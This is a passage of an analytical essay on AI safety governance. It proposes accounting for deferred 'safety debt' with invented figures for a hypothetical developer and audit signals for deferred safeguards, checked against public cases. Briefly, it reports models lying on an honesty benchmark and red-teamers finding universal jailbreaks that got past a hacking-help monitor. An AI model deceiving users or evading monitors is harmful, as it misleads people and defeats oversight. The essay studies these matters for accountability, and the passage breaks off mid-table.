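In its child safety guidance, Anthropic justifies delegation by arguing that customers control their product's design, users and content, so they are "best positioned to address risks" specific to their deployment. Some controls have to come from the company that builds the machine. When a customer connects a model to machinery that could hurt someone, Anthropic requires the equipment or a separate controller to enforce limits on things like speed, force or dose, whatever the model outputs.

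The French technician's question is similar. A microbiologist may have a good reason to ask how a bacterium becomes resistant. The firm can tell which of its users are microbiologists. If Halden does all the screening without knowing who is asking, it has to refuse many legitimate questions or answer some dangerous ones.

Delegation therefore seems sound when the recipient has accepted the task, can perform it and has the information it needs, and when someone checks the result. Halden could meet all of these conditions, but not through its contract clause alone.

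Acceptance should mean that the firm specifically agreed to provide the filter. A customer that ticks a box under a long usage policy has legally accepted the policy, but may not have noticed that it must now provide a filter. Halden could name the task and the date in the contract, and ask the firm to demonstrate a working French filter before it gets access. Halden would also have to tell the firm that Halden's own filter fails in French, preferably with examples. It might hesitate to share these because they show how to get around the filter, but it could do so in confidence.

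Checking needn't be expensive. Halden could send a few hundred test questions through the firm's product every month and count the dangerous answers. If the firm failed, Halden could switch off its access to biology answers until it fixed the problem. PIRG ran similar tests on the toys without special access, so a developer can hardly argue that such checks are impossible.

If any of the conditions isn't met, Halden is still responsible for the work, because it made the commitment and the people the filter is meant to protect never agreed to rely on a software firm instead.

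Governments face a similar question when they move spending to an agency outside the budget. Suppose a rail agency costs €100 million a year, earns €30 million from fares and borrows the other €70 million. If the accounts treat the agency as independent, its borrowing isn't counted in the government's deficit. As a rough test, European statisticians check whether the agency's sales cover at least half of its costs over several years, whatever the government calls it. This agency covers only 30%, so they would count it as part of the government and add the €70 million to the deficit. An agency that earned €60 million would normally stay outside. A similar doubt about whether a public company could cover its own costs lay behind Eurostat's questions about Portugal's payments to Metro Lisboa.

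The statisticians check whether the recipient can cover the cost, which is similar to asking whether a deployer can do the safety work. But their question is easier to answer, because an agency's costs and revenue are in the same currency, so they can compare the two and set a threshold of one half. They can also demand the agency's accounts, whereas a deployer rarely has to show anyone how well it screens requests.

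## Counting the full safety cost of a deployment

European statisticians can add a rail agency's losses to the government's deficit because someone has already counted them in euros, but nobody has made a similar count for safety work. Halden's system card may mention the three unfinished safeguards and the screening that Halden has left to customers. It doesn't estimate what this work will cost, who will pay for it, or how much harm the gaps could allow before the work is done.

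An account of these costs has to begin with a list of the missing work. Software engineers have some experience of keeping one.

### Safety debt in drone software

Programmers who take a shortcut to finish on time often have to do the job properly later, when it takes more work. They call the postponed work technical debt. In *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser extended the idea to safety while building software that flies several small drones at once for emergency services. Their team worked in sprints, short rounds of development that each end with a working version.

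Early versions could fly several drones together. The matching safety requirement was to keep them at least three meters apart at all times, but reliable collision avoidance proved much harder to build. To continue its outdoor tests, the team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes. It recorded the missing collision avoidance as "safety debt", meaning "unfulfilled safety obligations" that arise when a team puts a working release ahead of its safety requirements.

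The team also linked each hazard to the requirement that addressed it, and each requirement to its design and code, so anyone could look up which features depended on unfinished safety work. At the end of every sprint, a "Safety Master" led a review and had the final say on release. A version failed if it contained a feature without the matching safety requirement, or if the team had built the safeguard but not tested it properly. For a public river-rescue demonstration, the team planned more effort for testing than for development, so an estimate for Halden's language filter that covers only programming would be much too low.

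By the drone team's standard, Halden's release was like flying drones on overlapping routes, because business customers had the feature without the safeguards and no temporary rule kept them out of danger. But Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser tried their method only on their own university project, with a team of five to twelve people, while a Safety Master at Halden would have to delay a product that earns $5 million a week.

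Researchers have since applied the idea of technical debt to AI, though mostly to engineering problems such as unstable data. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 types of debt, which it links to 6 safety and 12 security concerns. Many of these debts stay hidden until something fails. Even an honest account will usually understate the debt, because it can include only the gaps that somebody has found.

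### When a chatbot becomes an agent

The drone team's debt came from decisions to postpone work. For AI, safety debt is better defined more broadly, as the work needed to close the gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one its safety claims require. A developer can therefore fall into debt without deciding to postpone anything, because its claims can stop being true.

The debt has a principal, interest and an exposure. For Halden's language filter, the principal is the work needed to finish the filter today. The interest is the extra work that delay adds, for instance because the engineers who know the code move to another team. The exposure is the harm that the unfinished filter could allow until somebody completes it.

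Halden could record each gap on a "debt card". The card for the filter could look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Halden's language filter |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The model refuses dangerous biology questions in all supported languages |
| Actual state | The filter works only in English |
| Principal | $1 million, including tests |
| Interest | About 3% a month |
| Exposure | Dangerous answers to anyone who asks in another language |
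| Temporary limit | None |
| Owner and date | Head of safeguards, 14 April |
| Evidence needed to close the card | The filter catches as many dangerous questions in each supported language as in English |

The last entry prevents Halden from closing the card as soon as the code is written. The most worrying entry is the temporary limit, because "None" means the full exposure lasts until at least 14 April.

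New debt can appear when a company turns a chatbot into an agent, a system that takes actions itself. Suppose the hospital-software firm's chatbot recommends which old blood samples to discard, and a technician throws them out about 18 hours later. The firm needs 8 hours to notice a bad recommendation and another hour to withdraw it, so it can act before the samples are gone. Then the firm connects the chatbot to the hospital's automated sample store, and the chatbot can destroy a sample within a minute.

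The firm's monitoring is as good as before, but it no longer passes a simple containment test, under which harm must take longer than detection and response together:

time until harm > time to detect + time to respond

The chatbot passed because 18 hours is more than 8 + 1, but the agent fails by almost nine hours. The firm now has to do safety work that it didn't have to do the day before. It could check every action before the tool carries it out, or have the tool move samples to a holding area for 24 hours before destroying them. The holding area is probably much cheaper, and it delays the harm instead of requiring the firm to act faster.

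Average times can be misleading. If Halden usually notices a problem within 8 hours but takes 60 over a weekend, even the holding area isn't enough on a Saturday. It is safer to compare the fastest plausible harm with the slowest plausible detection and response. The response also has to stop the harm. Suspending a user doesn't take back dangerous instructions they already have, so in such cases Halden has to act before the user sees the answer.

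The definition has one serious weakness: it measures gaps against the developer's own claims, so Halden could clear its debt by claiming less. If Halden deleted "in all supported languages" from its framework, it could throw away the card even though the filter would still fail in French. A fuller account has to include the possible harm whether or not Halden promised to prevent it.

### An account in four lines

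The full safety cost of a deployment is all the safety work it requires, no matter who does it or when, plus the expected harm while safety gaps remain. The account below is a proposal that nobody has yet applied to an AI developer.

| Line | What it includes | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work done before release | Tests and safeguards finished by release day | Developer |
| 2. Work owed afterwards | Open safety obligations, at what they will cost when the developer finishes them | Developer |
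| 3. Work left to deployers | Screening, supervision and checks that customers have to provide | Deployers |
| 4. Expected harm | The chance of a loss multiplied by its size, for as long as the gaps stay open | Mostly outsiders |

As in accrual accounting, the second line records the work when Halden owes it, not when Halden pays for it. Even a fully justified deferral belongs there. If Halden limits access in the meantime, the benefit appears as a smaller entry on the fourth line.

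Suppose Halden's next model is a larger release with 500 deployers. All the figures are invented and in millions of dollars, and they cover the first six months. Halden spends 20 on safety before the release. It puts off work that would have cost 12 on release day, but the cost grows by 3% a month, so Halden pays

12 × 1.03⁶ = 14.3

Each deployer spends 0.02, or $20,000, on screening its own users:

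500 × 0.02 = 10

While the gaps are open, there is a 0.5% chance each month of an accident that costs 200:

6 × 0.005 × 200 = 6

The total is 50.3. The release report would show only the 20 that Halden spent beforehand, about 40% of the full cost.

Now suppose Halden builds the screening once for everybody, at a cost of 3.

| $ million | Deployers do the screening | Halden does the screening |
|---|---|---|
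| Work done before release | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| Work owed afterwards | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Work left to deployers | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Expected harm | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Full safety cost** | **50.3** | **43.3** |

The cost in the release report rises by 3, but the full cost falls by 7. Halden has little reason to make this change by itself, because it would pay the 3 and its customers would save the 10. But it could recover its cost by charging each customer $6,000, and each would still save $14,000.

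The comparison assumes that Halden's version works as well as the 500 separate ones. It may not, because deployers know their users better than Halden does. The saving would disappear if the monthly chance of an accident were about 1.1% instead of 0.5%, which would raise the expected harm from 6 to 13.

The account can also help readers judge whether deferring the work was worthwhile. If finishing it before release would have closed all the gaps, Halden would have paid 12 instead of 14.3 and the expected harm of 6 would have disappeared, so the deferral cost 8.3 in total. Suppose finishing the work first would have delayed the release by two weeks and lost Halden 10 in revenue. The deferral then seems worthwhile overall, if revenue is a fair measure of what the model is worth to people. But Halden bears only 2.3 of the cost and outsiders bear the other 6, so Halden would gain from deferring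 the work even if finishing it first meant a delay of only four days.

### Counting each item once

Several costs could easily be counted twice. If Halden pays its customers to screen their users, the cost belongs only in Halden's part of the account. When Halden finishes a deferred safeguard, its cost moves from the second line to the developer's completed work. The 3% monthly growth should cover only the rising price of the work. If Halden's estimate also included lawsuits after an accident, the account would count the accident twice, because the fourth line already includes it.

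The fourth line needs the most care, because several gaps can lead to the same accident. Suppose the filter and the account monitoring are both missing, and each card lists a 0.5% monthly chance of the same loss of 200. Adding the two cards gives an expected harm of 12 over six months. But if the accident can happen only while both gaps are open, the cards count the same risk twice, and the correct figure is 6. Halden should estimate the harm once for the whole deployment, which might also show that closing the gap that is cheaper to close removes most of the danger.

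The opposite mistake is to leave an item out because nobody did the work. If half the deployers never screen their users, deployers spend only 5 of the expected 10, and the full cost appears to fall to 45.3 even though the deployment has become more dangerous. The account should keep the 10 for as long as deployers still owe the work, and raise the expected harm.

### Gaps nobody can price

Some gaps have no known fix. During a test of Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's drones, an operator took over manual control with the throttle in the lowest position, and the drone fell 30 meters and broke. The team wanted drones to hover during a handover, but another safety requirement gave the operator immediate control. As a stopgap, the team trained operators to check the switch, and it kept looking for a design that met both requirements. The team could estimate the cost of the training, but not the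 cost of a design it hadn't found.

AI developers face this problem whenever a safeguard depends on unsolved research. The entry for the principal is then "unknown", but developers can still keep up the fourth line. An unsolved gap as large as the one in the example would cost outsiders an expected $1 million for each month that Halden keeps selling the model without new limits.

A developer might be tempted to label gaps "unknown", because those gaps add nothing to the total. To discourage this, the account could state how many gaps have no estimate alongside the total, such as "50.3, plus two gaps without an estimate", and give the temporary limit for each one.

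Even the gaps that have a price need ranges. Suppose the cost of the deferred work might grow by 0% to 10% a month, each deployer might spend $10,000 to $50,000, and the monthly chance of an accident might be 0.1% to 2%. The full cost then lies between 38.2 and 90.3. A single figure of 50.3 is far too exact, although the true cost is unlikely to be at either end of the range, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction.

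*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that numerical scores are easy to compare and add up, but can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The EU Code lets developers choose between formats such as a risk score, a matrix and a probability distribution. One of its examples combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, so a company that follows the Code could fill in the fourth line in a form that regulators already accept. Developers may have little practice at expressing risk this way. Stelling and colleagues gave one safety framework a score of 0% on whether it states the risk it would accept as severity multiplied by probability.

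Rare catastrophes cause a bigger problem than ordinary uncertainty. Suppose there is also a tiny chance that Halden's model contributes to a disaster costing $1 trillion.

| Monthly chance of the disaster | Added expected harm over six months ($ million) | Full safety cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 56.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 110.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 600 | 650.3 |

Halden cannot reliably tell which row is right. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some risks, such as losing control of an AI system, have no relevant historical data. In the bottom row, moving the screening from deployers to Halden changes the total by about 1%, so the account would not help decide who should do it.

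*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts can't list all the outcomes of deploying the most capable AI, because many of the possible harms haven't happened and nobody has imagined them. Without a complete list, probabilities lose much of their meaning. This objection is convincing for unprecedented disasters, but less so for problems with a track record, such as chatbots that give children unsuitable answers.

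A developer can keep the extremes visible by reporting how likely each level of harm is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, did this by asking participants to divide 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In Halden's example, the developer would report a 97% chance of no accident in six months and a 3% chance of losing 200 or more. A company that set aside only the average loss of 6 would be far short if the accident happened.

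The points still depend on the experts' judgment. For catastrophes, it is probably better to leave the harm out of the sum and set a separate limit on the risk, such as a level above which Halden will not release the model. Reductions elsewhere in the account could then never make up for exceeding that limit.

A total also doesn't show who bears the cost. In the original example, Halden bears 34.3, the deployers 10 and outsiders 6. If Halden saved 8 by dropping some of its deferred work and the expected harm rose by 6, the total would fall by 2. Halden would keep all 8, while outsiders, who had no say in the decision, would face twice the expected harm. The account should therefore show each party's share next to the total.

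Some of the work a deployment creates falls on users and doesn't appear in the deployer's accounts. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do when a system fits their circumstances badly. Of the 385 whose answers could be classified, 52% reported problems with language or culture. Among users who had met unreliable or locally wrong answers, 91.5% checked what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. The survey didn't measure the time or money this took, so the third line can't include a dollar figure for it. Although the study covers usability rather than severe dangers, it shows how a developer's accounts can miss work that falls mostly on people outside its main markets. The failures of an English-only filter might also fall mostly on those people.

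### How far governments have come

Governments have been working on a similar problem for decades. Irwin's 2016 review of 28 advanced economies found good progress in accounting for unpaid bills but much less for civil-service pensions. The amount owed on a bill is known, whereas the cost of a pension depends on how long people live and what happens to wages and interest rates. If safety accounts develop in the same way, developers will soon record the work left on filters that are nearly finished but take much longer to record gaps that need new research, even though those gaps could be the most dangerous.

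Governments also still disagree about which liabilities to report. According to *Managing the Public Balance Sheet*, published by the British accountants' institute ICAEW, France's financial statements leave out public-sector pension liabilities, while those of Australia, Canada and New Zealand include them for central government. Two countries that had made identical promises could therefore report very different debts. Without common rules, AI developers with identical safety commitments could also report very different costs.

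The IMF's statistical manuals offer a useful compromise for promises that are hard to classify. *Pension Liabilities* (Stokoe, 2017) explains that employees' pensions go on the balance sheet, but future social security benefits don't. The manuals encourage governments to report those benefits in a memorandum item, a separate note outside the total. Halden could report its unpriced gaps in a similar note.

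Even with detailed standards, government financial reporting has improved slowly. Wang, Irwin and Murara studied the fiscal statistics of 186 countries from 2003 to 2013 and found gradual improvement, although most countries' reporting was still far from comprehensive. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Public Sector Financial Accountability Index 2025 Status Report* (2025) found that 31% of 169 jurisdictions reported on an accrual basis by 2024, up two percentage points from 2020. The federation's announcement, *Global Public Sector Shift to Accrual Accounting Steadies* (2025), attributes the slower-than-expected progress to the strains of the pandemic and projects 56% by 2030. That would be a rise of 25 points in six years, much faster than the two-point rise over the previous four.

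Outsiders can sometimes improve on a government's accounts without waiting for the government to do it. *Public Sector Balance Sheet Database* (Alves, De Clerck and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2020) describes an IMF dataset of what governments own and owe, which is comprehensive for 38 countries and narrower for 37 more countries and territories. An outsider compiling a similar account for Halden could find many of the open gaps in its system card and customer contracts, but would need figures from Halden and its deployers to estimate the cost of most of them.

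## Audit signals of deferred safety work

An auditor doesn't need to know what safety work will cost to notice that Halden is putting it off. Similarly, a tax inspector might notice that a restaurant buys enough flour for 300 pizzas a day but reports selling 100. The owner may have a good explanation, but the inspector knows to ask about the difference.

An audit signal is a measurable pattern that suggests a developer has deferred safety work and where to look for it. The seven signals below are proposals that nobody has yet tested on AI developers. The reconciliation residual adapts a published statistical method from research on government debt, and the near-limit test adapts one from research on company earnings. The count of overdue promises follows the way medical researchers have measured late drug studies. The other four signals are new.

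| Signal | Formula | Records needed | Can outsiders compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation residual | Change in independently counted open obligations − (obligations reported as opened − obligations reported as closed) | Two independent counts, and the developer's own reports | Only for published commitments |
| Late-work share | Required work finished after release, or still unfinished ÷ all work required by release | The framework, and dated proof of completion | Rarely |
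| Overdue promises | Number of unmet promises past their original date, and days since that date | Saved copies of each promise, and proof of completion | Often for documents, rarely for safeguards |
| Near-limit results | (Results just inside a limit − average of the two neighboring ranges) ÷ standard deviation | Many results from comparable tests | Yes, if developers publish enough results |
| Pre-release rule changes | Days from a loosened rule to a release it affects | Every version of the framework, and release dates | Yes |
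| Delegated controls | Controls assigned to deployers ÷ all required controls, and controls confirmed working ÷ controls assigned | The framework, contracts and tests of deployers' products | Partly |
| Untested use | Use of versions without their own safety tests ÷ all use | Usage logs, and the exact version behind each test | No, but they can list some of the versions |

### Two counts that should agree

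Suppose an auditor goes through Halden's framework, system cards and contracts on 1 January and finds 40 open safety obligations. On 1 July the auditor counts again and finds 58. Halden's reports for the same six months show that it opened 10 obligations and closed 4. The residual is

(58 − 40) − (10 − 4) = 12

Twelve obligations have appeared that Halden didn't report. The auditor then asks what they are and when each began. The formula is the stock-flow adjustment, applied to obligations instead of euros.

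One innocent explanation for a positive residual is that somebody has found an old gap. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed an error in the company's earlier cards. The test of whether models refuse harmful requests covers six languages, but xAI had run only the English prompts. An auditor who then added the other five languages to the list for those older models would get a positive residual, even though xAI had not knowingly hidden the gap.

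A large residual can also mean that a developer has started to report honestly. According to von Hagen and Wolff, Germany's debt rose in 1995 by over 6% of GDP more than its deficit explained, because the federal government officially took on the debts of the agency that had held East Germany's industries. Greece had a residual of almost 19% of GDP in 1994, when it recorded what the government owed to its central bank. In both countries, the residual appeared when the government recognized the debt, after the borrowing had taken place.

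The residual can also be negative. If the second count had found only 30 open obligations and Halden's reports had been the same, the residual would be −16. That would mean 16 obligations had disappeared without Halden reporting that it had done the work, perhaps because it had deleted or reworded a rule.

A single residual is therefore weak evidence, so the auditor should add up residuals from several half-years. A residual of +12 in one half-year and −12 in the next probably reflects timing, but timing would not explain a residual of +12 in every half-year.

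Halden's side of the comparison could come from its debt cards, which *Position*, a 2026 paper on AI safety debt, proposes keeping in a register. The auditor's count has to come from a different source, because an auditor who copied Halden's register would always find a residual of zero.

### Late work and overdue promises

Suppose Halden's framework requires 12 safeguards and tests before release, and 9 are ready on 3 March. The late-work share is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. This count treats a two-day task and a six-month project as equal, so the auditor should also calculate the share in hours. If the 9 finished items took 3,000 hours and the other 3 need 2,000, the share by hours is 40%.

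A high share may simply reflect a staged rollout or monitoring that needs real traffic, so the auditor should ask who could use the model while the work was unfinished.

Outsiders can rarely calculate this share because developers seldom publish when they finished their safeguards, though they sometimes publish part of the information needed. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had expert testers attack the system that monitors conversations for dangerous hacking help. The testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a safeguard on many different requests. They found 6 that worked on all the sample requests and 14 that worked on most. A second group found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have.

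OpenAI said it would fix the jailbreaks but decided not to delay the launch for them, since the model had other layers of protection. The fixes belong in the late-work share if OpenAI's framework required the monitor to withstand such attacks by release day. If it didn't, an auditor could still ask when OpenAI finished the fixes.

Overdue promises are easier for outsiders to count, at least when the promise is to publish something. If Halden promised its language filter by 14 April and hasn't delivered it by 1 July, the promise is 78 days overdue. The auditor keeps counting from 14 April even if Halden has since announced a new date, and records the change separately. Otherwise a developer could avoid ever being overdue by repeatedly postponing the deadline, as has happened with many drug studies in children.

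A promise without a deadline can't become overdue, so auditors need to list such promises separately and record how old each one is. On 1 July, Halden's promise to add identity checks "in the coming weeks" is 120 days old. OpenAI's promise to clarify its framework was 194 days old on 18 August 2026 and still unmet.

xAI's report on Grok 4 belongs on that list too. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released the model without publishing any safety tests. xAI later published a card dated 20 August. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for such reports, so nobody could strictly call the card overdue.

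Some overdue commitments are no longer worth keeping, for instance because the developer has found a better safeguard. When a developer gives this explanation, an auditor can check whether it announced the change before the deadline and what protected users afterwards.

### Results just inside a limit

Companies dislike reporting even a small loss. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found that unusually few US companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. If companies didn't adjust their earnings, the two should be about equally common. The pattern suggests that some companies turned small losses into small profits, for example by delaying an advertising campaign until the next year.

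The method has three steps. The researcher sorts the profits into ranges of equal width, estimates how many should fall in the range next to zero by averaging the two neighboring ranges, and compares the estimate with the actual number. Lahr (2014), in *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*, sets out the formula:

z = (n − (a + b) ÷ 2) ÷ s

Here n is the number of results in the range next to the limit, a and b are the numbers in the ranges on either side, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. If there are N results in all, with a share p in the middle range and a share q in the two neighboring ranges together, then

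s² = N × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ÷ 4 + pq]

Suppose researchers have 1,000 results from a test of how often AI models lie, with a limit of 50%. Of these, 60 fall between 40% and 45%, 90 between 45% and 50%, and 40 between 50% and 55%. The expected number in the middle range is 50, so there are 40 too many. The standard deviation is about 10.6, which makes z about 3.8. Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2.

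With only 20 results in the same proportions, z would be about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need nearly 300 results for z to reach 2. Studies of company earnings have far more. Santana and Sarquis (2021), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, repeated the original analysis on 426,697 annual results from 116 countries. They confirmed that companies seem to avoid small losses, but unlike Burgstahler and Dichev, they found no consistent sign that companies avoid small drops in profit.

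No AI developer has published anything like this many comparable results. xAI has published a handful for MASK, the honesty test on which its August 2025 framework set a 50% limit. Six of the results from that year are:

| Model | Share of lies on MASK |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% |
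| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% |

Three results lie within five points below the limit and none within five points above it. If results that close were equally likely to fall on either side, all three would fall below it one time in eight, which is far too often to suggest manipulation. The results also aren't independent, since four of them come from two models that xAI tested in two modes each. xAI also published two results well over the limit, which a company manipulating its figures would probably have avoided.

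Even with thousands of results, the method can give false alarms. It assumes that the expected number of results in a range lies halfway between the numbers in the neighboring ranges, which fails if the results naturally peak next to the limit. The width of the ranges also affects the outcome. When Lahr replaced the usual arbitrary width with one based on the data, many clusters that were significant in earlier studies no longer were. One apparent cluster, in the gap between companies' earnings and analysts' forecasts, came from rounding. AI developers also round their results, so a true 49.6% may appear as 50%.

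Other critics argued that the cluster of small profits came from how researchers scaled earnings and selected companies. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the critics' own methods had hidden the cluster. When they adjusted the width of the ranges to company size, the cluster returned in all but the smallest quarter of companies, where the evidence was inconclusive. Degiannakis et al. support the original interpretation with a different method, which they say works on smaller samples. The case for the earnings pattern is therefore fairly strong. But a cluster shows that some companies managed their earnings without identifying which ones, as Burgstahler and Chuk note, so an auditor couldn't use it to accuse Halden.

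A result just inside a limit can also mean that the limit worked, as when Halden's model lies 53% of the time and Halden trains it to be more honest until the figure is 49%. The result is suspicious if Halden instead changes nothing and keeps testing until a result falls below 50%. Suppose the model's true rate is 51% and each test has 1,000 fresh questions. A single test has about a 26% chance of giving a result below 50%, but five tests have about a 78% chance of giving at least one. The auditor should ask how many times Halden ran the test and what it changed between runs.

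The auditor should also save the first version of each result. xAI published the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and corrected several results five days later, including the one for MASK. Developers should correct their mistakes, but a correction could move a result across a limit after the model is on sale.

### Rules that change before a release

The date of a framework change is a poor signal on its own, because large developers release models so often. Suppose Halden releases six models a year and an auditor flags every change to its framework in the 60 days before a release. If those periods don't overlap, they cover 360 days of the year, so the auditor would flag almost any change.

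Real framework changes have the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates two updates to Google's framework to February and September 2025. Both came less than three months before a major release, Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and Gemini 3 Pro in November. xAI replaced its framework with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. The new law is a better explanation for that timing than any model release.

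A change should therefore count as a signal only when it loosens a rule that would have applied to the model. Its timing matters only if the release would have failed the old wording. Even then, the developer may have a good reason for the change, since companies often discover that a rule is badly written only when they apply it to a real model.

The signal should also include cases where a developer changes what a rule means without editing it. OpenAI published its narrower reading of the misalignment clause in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card, so the gap between the change and the release was zero days. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, according to Fortune (2026). That would have given outsiders a chance to object beforehand.

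xAI's exemption for Grok Code Fast 1 also appeared only with the release. The follow-up question would have been useful here, because the exemption rested on the model's being a coding tool. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that people could also use it as a general-purpose chat model.

Comparing developers with one another won't help an auditor much if they all loosen their rules together. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". An auditor therefore has to compare each company's current rules with its own earlier ones.

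### Controls left to deployers

Suppose Halden's framework requires 20 controls and Halden assigns 5 of them to deployers, so the first share is 25%. With 500 deployers, there should be 2,500 controls in operation. That is far too many to inspect, but the auditor can test a random sample of 100. If 62 work, the second share is 62%, give or take about 10 percentage points.

The second share matters more. Halden could reasonably assign half its controls to deployers if nearly all of those controls worked. But even one missing control could be serious if nothing else protected hospital patients.

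xAI gave developers an optional control with Grok 4 Fast. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reported that adding an instruction to answer truthfully cut the share of lies from 47% to 21% when the model reasoned first, and from 63% to 54% when it didn't. xAI's own standard instructions for the model didn't include this one, though another passage in the same card implies that they did. It recommended that developers add it, and leave reasoning on, where truthfulness was particularly important.

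A deployer may have good reasons to leave such an instruction out, for example in an app that writes crime novels, where the characters have to lie. An auditor would ask xAI how many of the deployers that needed the instruction had added it. xAI could probably check this for requests that pass through its own servers.

Some controls are easier to confirm because another company supplies them. On its model catalog page *Grok-4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*, Microsoft requires customers to use safety instructions and Microsoft's content filter, and tells them to run their own evaluations and add suitable safeguards. Microsoft should be able to see whether a customer has turned the filter on, but it can't easily tell whether the customer ran a proper evaluation.

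### Versions without their own tests

Suppose the AI developer Halden receives 100 million requests in June. Of these, 70 million go to the version Halden tested, 20 million to a mode that reasons for longer, and 10 million to an upgrade released in May. If neither the mode nor the upgrade has its own safety tests, the untested share of requests is 30%.

Safety test results for one version of a model sometimes apply to another. xAI tested Grok 4.1 for dangerous abilities only in its Thinking mode, which makes sense if that mode is the more capable one. But testing Grok 4 Fast only in its reasoning mode would have understated how often it lied, because its rate of lying was 47% with reasoning and 63% without.

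OpenAI used a similar shortcut for a safeguard. The testers who attacked GPT-5.3-Codex's monitoring system did so with two earlier models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the newer model could change some results, but thought a significant change unlikely. An auditor assessing any such claim needs to know exactly what the developer tested and what has changed since.

Google has a more systematic argument for not testing every version. It sets its alert thresholds low enough to leave a buffer. If a model stays below a threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. When Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026, this argument could have justified relying on the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, except in cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so by Google's own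 reasoning the buffer no longer applied there.

Google had also treated an earlier version of Deep Think differently, giving it its own model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). For the February upgrade, Google published a separate document of benchmark results, which includes the model's performance on a chemistry olympiad (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, 2026).

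On launch day, outsiders could see that the upgrade had no published safety tests of its own, but they couldn't see how much people used it. It probably made up a small share of Gemini use, since Google restricted access. Even a small share could matter, because a dangerous user might choose the most capable mode.

### The signals applied to five known cases

The table shows which signals would have fired in five documented cases, using only public evidence.

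| Case | Signal | Date | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Overdue promises, possibly untested use | 25 March 2025 | Google released the model without the report it had promised for major releases. The first card came 22 days later |
| Deep Think upgrade | Untested use | 12 February 2026 | Scores had jumped, there was no new card, and Google replied that the older tests applied. A card followed on 19 February |
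| GPT-5.3-Codex | Pre-release rule changes. Late-work share, if the clause applied | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI published its new reading of the clause and admitted that its monitoring fell short of the standard |
| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 | Pre-release rule changes | 26 August 2025 | xAI exempted a model that had scored 72% against a limit of 50% |
| xAI: Grok 4 Fast | Delegated controls | 19 September 2025 | xAI recommended that developers add the honesty instruction |
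| xAI: Grok 4.1 | None. One near-limit result is too few | 17 November 2025 | The model scored 49% |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Reconciliation residual, if negative | February 2026 | The old policy contained a promise to pause and the new one didn't |

Anthropic's change fits the signals least well, which seems right, because an open change of policy isn't hidden deferral. If Anthropic's reports didn't list the dropped duties as closed, an auditor would get a negative residual, even though Anthropic had already explained publicly where those duties went. The signal for rule changes would apply only if Anthropic then released a model that the old policy would have stopped, and Gallagher doesn't identify one.

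In the other cases, the signals would have added little, because journalists and watchdog groups noticed most of these problems within days or weeks. If the signals are useful, it will be for the many updates and smaller releases that nobody is watching.

The table shows that the signals fit some known cases. It doesn't measure their accuracy, because those cases helped shape the signals and had all already drawn complaints. The signals might appear just as often in releases with no deferred work.

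### How to measure false alarms

A proper test would need ordinary releases as well as suspicious ones. Researchers could start with METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks and list everything those companies released over two years, including upgrades and new modes. They could then pick 120 releases at random, leaving out the cases in the table.

Researchers would then have to write down the rules before looking at the sample. Otherwise, they could choose rules that gave the result they preferred. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 97 days after the company's new framework. A signal covering the previous 90 days would miss the change of framework, while one covering 100 days would include it.

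Two teams would work separately. The first would calculate the signals from the records available on release day. The second would use dated internal records to decide whether the developer had deferred required work, without seeing the signals. The second team should also record whether the developer had disclosed the deferral and whether it was justified, since a signal that mostly flagged well-run staged rollouts would be of little use.

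Published safety ratings can't replace the second team. For example, the Future of Life Institute moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in its summer 2026 index, but its reviewers may have relied on some of the same public events that set off the signals. If so, the ranking isn't a fully independent check on the signals.

Suppose the results for one signal look like this:

| | Signal fired | Signal didn't fire | Total |
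|---|---|---|---|
| Required work deferred | 14 | 6 | 20 |
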